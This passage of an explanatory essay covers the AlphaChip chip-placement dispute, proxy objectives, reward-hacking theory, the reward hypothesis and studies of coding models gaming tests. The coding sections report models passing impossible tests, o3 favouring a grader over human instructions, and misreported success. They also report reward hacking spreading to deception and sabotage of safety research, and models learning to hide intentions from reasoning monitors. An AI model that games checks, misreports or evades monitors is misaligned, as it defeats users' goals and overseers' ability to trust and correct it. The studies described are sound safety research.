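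The test used Google's private designs, so Cheng's group at the University of California, San Diego, ran its own test on public designs. Google had released much of its code in 2022, and the group reconstructed some of the missing parts. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reports that annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four of six tests on modern designs, and in all 17 on an older set. The annealing method had also improved, with more kinds of move and better starting layouts.

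Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, drew harsher conclusions. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined Cheng's results with those of an unpublished study from inside Google, and concluded that Google's method was slower and worse than annealing, commercial software and human designers. In a later version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), he argues that the original comparisons were weak:

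- Google tested five private blocks, although researchers in the field routinely use public designs.
- Google ran RePlAce on clusters of standard cells, which its designers had not intended.
- A method that places macros one at a time cannot go back and correct an early mistake, as annealing can.

Markov also alleges cherry-picking and misreporting, but AlphaChip's lead researchers deny any misconduct. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) points out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and did not disclose that he had co-written the unpublished study. A committee at Google had found that the study's data did not support its conclusions.

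Goldie and colleagues' technical reply is mainly about Cheng's 2023 tests. Cheng's group gave AlphaChip no practice on other chips, which Goldie and colleagues compare to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. The group also used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16. It stopped some runs while AlphaChip was still improving, and its chip designs used older manufacturing technology than Google's. These objections are serious, especially the first, because learning from earlier chips is the main advantage a learner should have over annealing.

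In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the 2021 paper it had published, warning that the paper's performance claims were in question. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the researchers. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, the name AlphaChip and the release of a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov replies that the addendum adds only one more private block and leaves the main concerns unanswered.

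Cheng's group then repeated its study with Google's pre-trained network, 256 processes collecting training data and twice the recommended amount of training. It also added designs for a 7-nanometre process, close to what Google uses. It still found that annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of nine tests. Versions of AlphaChip did best in the other three, all on the largest of the three designs.

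The margins were often small. On a version of the Ariane processor that Google had published, annealing scored 0.750 and AlphaChip 0.761, where lower is better. Google had reported a worse AlphaChip score, 0.787, for the same design, so Cheng's group had evidently not impaired its performance. The difference in computing time was much larger. On BlackParrot, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours and annealing about 900.

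The new study partly supports Google's claim that practice helps. On a design with 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's network. However, it took 189 hours, and annealing found a better layout in ten. Google recommends that companies practise on their own blocks, according to The Decoder. Cheng's group tried this with altered copies of the test designs and got worse results than with Google's network, but the copies were much less varied than the blocks a chip company would have.

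On public designs, a learned method has not shown an advantage over annealing, even on the exact objective it trained on. This is evidence against general learning but little evidence for specialised knowledge, because annealing is also a very general method that needs only a score and a list of possible changes. AlphaChip may do better on Google's private blocks, but outsiders can't check. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published independent reproduction of the 2021 results.

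### Whether a better score means a better chip

Even a program that minimised the proxy cost perfectly might not produce the best chip. Cheng and colleagues completed the wiring of each layout with commercial software and measured the results. For BlackParrot on an older, 45-nanometre process, they were:

| | Annealing | AlphaChip | Commercial program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.878 | 0.970 | 1.024 | 1.263 |
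| Wire (metres) | 28.9 | 33.2 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| Power (watts) | 4.51 | 4.57 | 4.43 | 4.47 |
| Worst timing violation (trillionths of a second) | 230 | 230 | 144 | 97 |
| Total timing violation (billionths of a second) | 3,013 | 1,487 | 356 | 322 |

Lower is better in every row. Annealing has the best proxy cost but by far the worst total timing violation, while the human expert has the worst proxy cost and the best timing. Cadence's commercial program, which doesn't use Google's formula, produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine tests and took 20 minutes on this design.

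BlackParrot is an unusually clear case, so the group also measured how well the proxy predicts quality in general. They took a set of AlphaChip's layouts for one design, compared every possible pair, and calculated Kendall's rank correlation:

$$\tau=\frac{n_+-n_-}{n_++n_-}$$

Here $n_+$ is the number of pairs in which the layout with the better proxy cost also did better on the final measurement, and $n_-$ is the number in which it did worse. The 15 layouts in the 2023 study form 105 pairs. For power, the proxy ranked 55 pairs correctly and 50 incorrectly, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.048. The table converts the correlations from both studies into the share of pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, which would be 50% by chance.

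| Final measurement | 2023 study (15 layouts, 45 nm) | 2025 study (30 layouts, 7 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length | 63% | 70% |
| Power | 52% | 66% |
| Worst timing violation | 60% | 53% |
| Total timing violation | 52% | 55% |

Goldie and colleagues object that the 2023 study considered only layouts with a proxy cost below 0.9, which excluded most of the study's own results. The objection is reasonable, because terrible layouts probably score badly on both the proxy and the final measurements, so including them would raise the correlation. But a good optimiser mostly chooses between good layouts, and among those the proxy is a poor predictor of timing.

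They also argue that weak correlations are normal in machine learning, since language models train on guessing the next word, which is a noisy signal. The comparison is limited because random noise averages out over enough text, while a formula that omits timing does so for every layout, and more training can't correct the omission.

Timing results also vary widely between training runs. In Cheng and colleagues' 2023 study, 18 runs on Ariane had an average total timing violation of 65 billionths of a second, with a standard deviation of 37 billionths. Markov therefore doubts that the timing results on Google's five blocks mean much. However, AlphaChip's worst violation was smaller than the human designers' on all five blocks, which would happen by luck only about once in 32 times if the two were equally good. Its total violations are less impressive, because the humans did better on three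 of the blocks.

Google's best evidence on final quality is a blind test from May 2020, described by Goldie and colleagues. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements without knowing who or what had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Its layouts also ranked first more often than those by human experts. The test avoids the proxy problem because it used final measurements, but nobody outside Google can examine the data because Google says its software licences forbid publishing such comparisons.

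Google has also used AlphaChip's layouts for 10 blocks in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. A company would be unlikely to put bad layouts into chips worth billions of dollars to please its researchers, so this is good evidence that the layouts are usable and that Google's engineers preferred them to their own for those blocks. It is weaker evidence about whether annealing or newer commercial software would have done better. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results that might settle this, but they supplied none.

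The two bodies of evidence may be compatible. Google's engineers know their manufacturing process and can adjust the proxy's weights to suit it, so the proxy may work better on TPUs than on Cheng's designs. If so, part of AlphaChip's success depends on people who can judge finished chips and correct the proxy when it is misleading.

With unlimited computing, Google would not need a proxy, because AlphaChip could train on the design software's measurements. This case is therefore consistent with the in-principle claim. The main obstacle to the practical claim is the shortage of evaluations. Even with 1,000 copies of the software running at once, 10,000 evaluations of 72 hours each would take a month, and AlphaChip would need that many for every block it trained on. Using extra computing to optimise the existing proxy would only find layouts that score better on a formula weakly linked to timing.

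Some researchers are now trying to replace the formula. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that the quality of a layout also depends on power delivery, the space left around macros and electrical effects. It argues for learning the reward from layouts made by experts. Such a reward could include considerations that engineers have never written down, but it would require a supply of expert layouts, and a program rewarded for producing similar layouts may find it hard to do better than the experts.

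## Software: code rewarded for passing tests

Google's engineers knew that their formula for chip layouts was a stand-in for the real goal, but in 2016 researchers at OpenAI discovered that they had been relying on a stand-in without realising it. They had used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress along it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race.

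The program found a lagoon where it could steer its boat in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it never finished the race. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20% more on average than human players. The game's score was a misspecified objective, meaning that its best solutions were not the ones the researchers wanted.

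DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a case of reward shaping, in which a designer rewards steps on the way to a goal as well as the goal itself. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards are *potential-based*. For that, the designer gives every position $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance left to the finish, and pays

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

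for each move from $s$ to $s'$. If $\gamma$ is 1, the boat earns a point for every metre it gets closer to the finish and loses a point for every metre it falls back, so a full circle is worth nothing. This removes the incentive to circle, but it can't correct a goal that was wrong in the first place.

### What tests leave out

Programmers check software with automated tests, each of which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing all the tests is therefore a formally specified objective, and usually quick to evaluate. Companies can train language models on it in the same way as on mathematics problems with known answers.

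Tests rarely capture everything the programmer meant. Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises leap years, and writes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes all three, but it gets 2100 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. One more test would catch this mistake. But a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about $3\times10^{38}$ possible inputs, and a billion tests would cover a negligible fraction of them. Most tests also don't measure whether other people can read the code and change it later.

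### Goodhart's law and unhackable proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people start aiming at it. For example, a university's rejection rate may be a sign of its standards, until universities start rejecting strong applicants to look more selective. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

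Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy is open to this problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

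In that case, a learner can raise its proxy score by switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ while doing worse at the real goal. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is also unhackable but useless. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy *trivial*.

Suppose a program either works or is broken, so that a policy is just a probability $p$ of producing a working program. If the true reward is 1 for a working program and 0 for a broken one, the expected true reward is $p$. A proxy that gives $a$ for a working program and $b$ for a broken one has an expected value of $b+(a-b)p$. This proxy is safe and useful only if $a$ is larger than $b$, which makes it the true reward rescaled and shifted by a constant, so it ranks all policies the same way. If $a$ is smaller, the proxy reverses the ranking, and if they are equal, it gives every policy the same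 value.

With a third outcome, it might seem that a proxy could safely ignore some distinctions:

| Outcome | True reward | Reward from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0 | 0 |
| Works, but is hard to maintain | 1 | 1 |
| Works and is well written | 3 | 1 |

The tests never rank a worse outcome above a better one, but they can still misrank policies. A policy that always writes working code of the poorer kind scores 1 on the tests and has a true reward of 1. A policy that writes good code nine times out of ten and broken code otherwise scores 0.9 on the tests, but its true reward is 2.7. A learner that moved from the second policy to the first would raise its test score and become much less useful.

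Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any unhackable proxy is either trivial or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Policies can vary these frequencies in every direction, so two different sets of weights will rank some pair of policies differently. Considering only policies that are close to the best under the proxy doesn't help, because there is still room to vary the frequencies.

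If the list of policies is finite, useful proxies can be unhackable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms that its owner values equally. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no combination that scores higher on those two rooms is worse overall. A reward for the attic alone can be hacked, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the general result to say that a finite list always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies differ in more than one direction. This condition fails when there are only two possible outcomes.

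The definition is strict. A single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever come across those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also describe a common pattern in practice, in which the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then collapses while the proxy keeps rising. (Training too hard on a reward model, a neural network that predicts human judgements, can have the same effect.)

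*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes defining reward hacking by its results. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. The CoastRunners program's behaviour would count as reward hacking if the true goal was to finish the race. A coding model that sometimes games its tests would not count if it still writes better software than the base policy. Most studies of coding models use the term more broadly and count individual cases, whatever the overall result.

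### How often coding models game their tests

METR, which measures AI abilities, reported in 2025 that advanced models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating on its research tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. Cheating rates are hard to measure because someone has to read the code and decide whether each solution is genuine. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem by using tasks that no model could pass without cheating.

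The researchers started with two existing benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, which contains real bugs and requests from large open-source projects. They then had a language model alter the tests to contradict each task's written description. The "one-off" version changed a single expected answer, while the "conflicting" version kept the original test and added another that required a different answer to the same question. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that neither the original human solution nor an unchanged program could pass. The instructions gave the description priority over the tests and prohibited changing the tests, so any pass meant that the model being tested had broken the rules.

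OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, o3 passed 49% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Models cheated much less on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. These rates measure how often a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly, so they don't show how often it cheats in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

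*SpecBench* (2026) uses tasks that a model can complete. The model sees one set of tests while it works, and the researchers hold back a second set for the same task. If a program $c$ passes a share $s_{\text{val}}(c)$ of the visible tests and $s_{\text{test}}(c)$ of the hidden ones, the "reward hacking gap" is

$$\Delta(c)=s_{\text{val}}(c)-s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 25 percentage points. This gap directly measures how much the visible score overstates the result, but it doesn't distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. The leap-year function would also have a gap if the hidden tests included 2100.

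Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews this research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a grave danger. Three of the studies from 2026 counted very different things:

| Researchers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack | about 80% |
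| Cursor, which makes a coding tool | Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro that relied on retrieving a known answer, as judged by another model | 63% |
| Transluce, a research group | Real coding sessions with severe cases of misreporting success or weakening oversight | nearly 2% |

The figure for real sessions is probably the best guide to what users experience, though milder cases were much more common. The studies' figures differ partly because they counted different things, and perhaps also because some tasks were harder. Kunvar Thaman, who built a similar benchmark, found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

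It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models, where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. SpecBench found less reward hacking in more capable models. However, models' methods of cheating have become more elaborate, and this can make test results hard to use. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on METR's software tasks, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

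### Effects beyond the tests

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to reward hack during training had drastically increased other kinds of misbehaviour. According to Rogero's summary, these included deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in casual conversation, but not in more complex tasks.

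This makes the damage from a faulty objective hard to contain. A bad reward in training changes the model itself, which can then apply what it learned to tasks the reward never covered, through the same generality that makes it useful. AlphaEvolve's search leaves the language model unchanged, so a bad scoring program spoils only that search.

Anthropic had some success with a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is still following instructions. The model may then be less likely to develop a general habit of breaking rules. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and later experiments found gaps in the protection. Inoculation prompting also leaves the faulty tests in place, although it can help developers find them.

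### Passing tests and acceptable work

A high test score can be misleading even when the model doesn't cheat. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI made it by having experts review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. A model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or request, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see.

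In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that the description left open. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used any other name.
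- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. In one case the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

These 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI judged them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human, so a model that had not been trained on the problems or their solutions could hardly have scored above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. The problems and solutions were public, however, and some models had been trained on them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of certain problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI concluded that further improvements in score would mostly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data.

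OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that advice. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Many of the flaws again made tests reject correct work. But human reviewers found that for 9.4% of the tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

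These audits checked whether the tests matched the task description. Project maintainers have a higher standard, because new code also has to fit in with the rest of the project. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI and, for comparison, 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had accepted years before. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each change.

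The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR expressed the models' results as a share of that figure. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the automated tests. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the bug.

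The models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, so whether a maintainer would accept a change is a matter of judgement and not a formally specified objective.

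Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to make this judgement more exact. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 developers to set tasks from the open-source projects they maintain and to write down what an acceptable solution must do. A solution scores zero if it fails any of the criteria marked as blocking, and the rest contribute to a weighted score. Many of the criteria are not stated in the instructions. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a related part, a good solution should fix both.

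Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at the launch in October 2026, with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The eight models that Cognition compared were also further apart under the stricter standard, with scores from 17.7% to 45.5%, compared with 43.9% to 54.6% on the previous version. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers had found subtle faults in the originals.

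### Does reward hacking confirm the claim?

Reward hacking can be read as support for the claim that general methods can optimise any formally specified objective. The CoastRunners program was supposed to maximise its points, and it outscored human players. On this reading, the learning method worked, and whoever chose the objective made the mistake. Reward hacking can also be read as a sign that the claim has little practical value. People want working software, and if a stronger optimiser is better at finding code that passes the tests but doesn't work, more computing power could make the result worse.

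The first reading fits the boat better than it fits coding models. Nobody trained GPT-5 on ImpossibleBench, and its instructions there ranked the description above the tests, so it failed at its stated objective when it passed the tests anyway. It probably did this because earlier training had rewarded passing tests and the habit carried over. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, is consistent with this explanation. Rogero reports that when human instructions conflicted with what a grading program would reward, o3 favoured the grading program, and did so more as training progressed. Training can thus produce a model that pursues high scores in general rather than the objective a user states.

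Models may also cheat more severely when they are stuck. Cheating is then a sign that the model could not solve the problem, so a high score is poor evidence of ability, even where it clearly shows that the model optimised for passing the tests.

The second reading goes too far in the other direction, because tests evidently carry a lot of information about quality. After METR's adjustment, maintainers would have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests, even though the models had no chance to revise them. Training on tests can produce useful programmers. Still, Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies however much computing is used. Extra resources help a learner do better on the tests it has, but somebody still has to notice what those tests leave out.

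### Instructions, hidden tests and better specifications

Zhong and colleagues evaluated several ways to reduce cheating on the conflicting versions of their tasks. The simplest was to change the instructions. The strictest instructions told the model to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault and not fit its code to the test. The researchers also gave the model a formal way to end the task and hand it to a person.

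| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | o3 | LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Option to hand over the task | GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to hand over the task | o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

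Instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but made little difference on realistic ones. On the realistic problems, the option to hand over the task reduced cheating by OpenAI's models much more than instructions did, though it had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests that the models sometimes cheated because they had no accepted way to give up. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

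Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero. It also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks, because programmers and models both use tests to find their mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores and stopped some of the cheating. Hidden tests offer weaker protection during training, because the reward depends on them and each attempt reveals a little about what they accept, and hiding them doesn't fix gaps in what they check.

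Another approach is to use a second language model to look for cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, such monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the code is more complex. Monitors can also read a model's written reasoning, where the model often refers openly to the exploit. But Rogero cites OpenAI research in which penalising a model for what a monitor found in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions while it continued to hack, because the monitor's verdict had become another proxy to optimise.

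Better specifications deal with the cause, and they seem to help. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the first version of the benchmark accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does. But writing such specifications takes a lot of expert time. At 40 hours each, that version's 150 tasks took about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work. At the same rate, a training set of 10,000 tasks would take about 200 years of full-time work.

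## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

Reinforcement learning can pursue a goal, even a perfectly specified one, only after someone writes it as a reward. If people can write every goal this way, a method that maximises reward well enough could pursue any goal they state. Otherwise, standard reinforcement learning cannot pursue some formally specified objectives, however much computing power it has.

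### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that intelligence and all the abilities that make it up can be understood as ways of earning as much reward as possible.

AI researchers have traditionally given each ability its own goal. McGill University's lecture slides on the article *Reward is Enough* give the example of perception, where the goal is to recognise objects. In the article, Silver and his co-authors argue that one goal could produce all the abilities if the environment is rich enough. They imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it would have to tell pebbles from other objects, find beaches, understand tides, and eventually persuade people to help or invent machines. Perception, knowledge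 and language would all develop because each helps the agent collect more pebbles. Something similar happened on a small scale with AlphaZero, which became good at openings, attack and endgames although DeepMind rewarded it only for the result of each game.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that the article repeats its thesis instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism is largely fair, because almost any successful behaviour can be described afterwards as maximising some reward. The hypothesis also doesn't cover how long learning would take. AlphaStar and the mathematical provers needed human examples before rewards were much use.

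The article suggests that a kitchen robot might maximise healthy eating, positive feedback from its user, or the user's endorphins, the body's own painkillers. These rewards would produce very different behaviour. A robot maximising endorphins, for example, might serve mostly chocolate. The article gives no method for choosing between them, though Silver and Sutton later tried to provide one. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, compares the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips uses up everything people need. The McGill slides suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title, which would allow for goals that are not rewards.

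### Two corridors and no suitable reward

In 2004, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a reward, a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this is true, and if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

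Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, made the hypothesis precise enough to test. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learner, Bob, and can communicate it only through rewards. The rewards must be *Markov*, which means that they depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Alice can describe her task in three ways:

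- as a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable
- as a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- as a ranking of *trajectories*, which are particular sequences of states and actions. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point in under 20.

For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues found a small environment in which no Markov reward expresses what Alice wants.

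Suppose a robot passes through two corridors and should keep to the same side, left or right, in both. Let $x_L$ and $x_R$ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and $y_L$ and $y_R$ the rewards in the second.

| First corridor | Second corridor | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $x_L+y_L$ | Yes |
| Right | Right | $x_R+y_R$ | Yes |
| Left | Right | $x_L+y_R$ | No |
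| Right | Left | $x_R+y_L$ | No |

To express the task, both acceptable policies must earn more than both unacceptable ones. But the acceptable totals add up to $x_L+x_R+y_L+y_R$, and so do the unacceptable ones, so this is impossible. Discounting doesn't help, because it only changes the sizes of $y_L$ and $y_R$. (Abel and colleagues use the mirror image of this task, in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the two actions in one state turns either task into the other.)

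Such cases are common. The researchers generated random sets of acceptable policies for environments with about four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed as a reward. The share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward works in both.

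The corridor problem has two easy fixes. If Alice needs only one acceptable policy, she can reward keeping left everywhere, though the robot will then be reluctant to switch to the right when something blocks the left side of both corridors. Or she can add the robot's previous choice to the state and reward the robot for repeating it. This makes the reward Markov again, so the result mainly limits rewards that have no memory of earlier choices. But adding memory can greatly increase the number of states. If a task depends on 20 earlier choices between two options, the learner may have to distinguish more than a million histories.

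### What a goal must be like

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a preference between *histories* (records of everything the agent observes and does) and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new. The last column gives examples of goals that break each axiom.

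| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good. | Being both just and merciful, if nothing makes the two comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | Following a committee's majority votes, which can go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option never reverses the preference between them. | Earning as much as possible within a limit on average energy use |
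| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | Safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same first step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. | Keeping to the same side in both corridors |

If the axioms hold, there is a utility $u$ for histories, a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that

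$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t\cdot h$ is a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$. This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also published a proof of the theorem in Lean.

The limit on energy use is probably the most common of these goals in practice. Suppose a delivery company wants the highest average income that keeps average energy use to 10 units a day, and has three plans:

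| Plan | Income per day | Energy per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 16 |
| C | 20 | 2 |

The company prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. Suppose it tosses a coin each morning and uses plan C whenever the coin lands heads. If it uses A on the other days, it earns an average of 40 and uses an average of 6 units. If it uses B instead, the averages are 60 and 9 units, which is within the limit, so it prefers B. Independence rules out this reversal, and no single reward can reproduce it.

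Aversion to risk can also prevent a goal from being written as a reward. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the objective subtracts more than two points for each unit of variance in the total, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. A policy that ignores the past can't do this. As in the corridor example, the fifth axiom fails, and adding the first number to the state solves the problem.

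The fifth axiom is needed only to make the reward Markov. If the first four hold, a designer can set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The goal of maximising the expected value of any score assigned to finite histories can therefore be written as a reward, as long as the reward may depend on the past. Such goals include winning at chess, factoring numbers and passing tests.

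The remaining exceptions are goals that break one of the first four axioms. Some of these may be less common than they sound. For example, a delivery company that gave safety absolute priority would never send out a van, because driving always carries some risk. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns against ignoring the other exceptions, because anyone who writes down a reward has assumed that all their values can be compared with one another. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that having many drives is not an obstacle in itself. Food can be worth more to a hungry animal if hunger is part of the state. Drives that require some average to stay above a minimum are difficult to write as a reward, for the same reason as the company's energy limit.

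Another general method may still be able to optimise a goal that no reward can express. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare about a dozen ways of stating goals. Markov rewards cannot express limits on averages or certain forms of risk aversion, but dynamic programming, the family of step-by-step methods that includes value iteration, can still solve such problems. Strict priorities are harder to handle this way. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) keeps ordinary rewards but combines them in ways other than addition, which helps if, for example, a designer cares about the worst moment of a run rather than the total. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for dropping reward functions altogether and calls the reward hypothesis "a barrier to progress" on long, complex video games such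 as Zelda.

### Goals with no deadline

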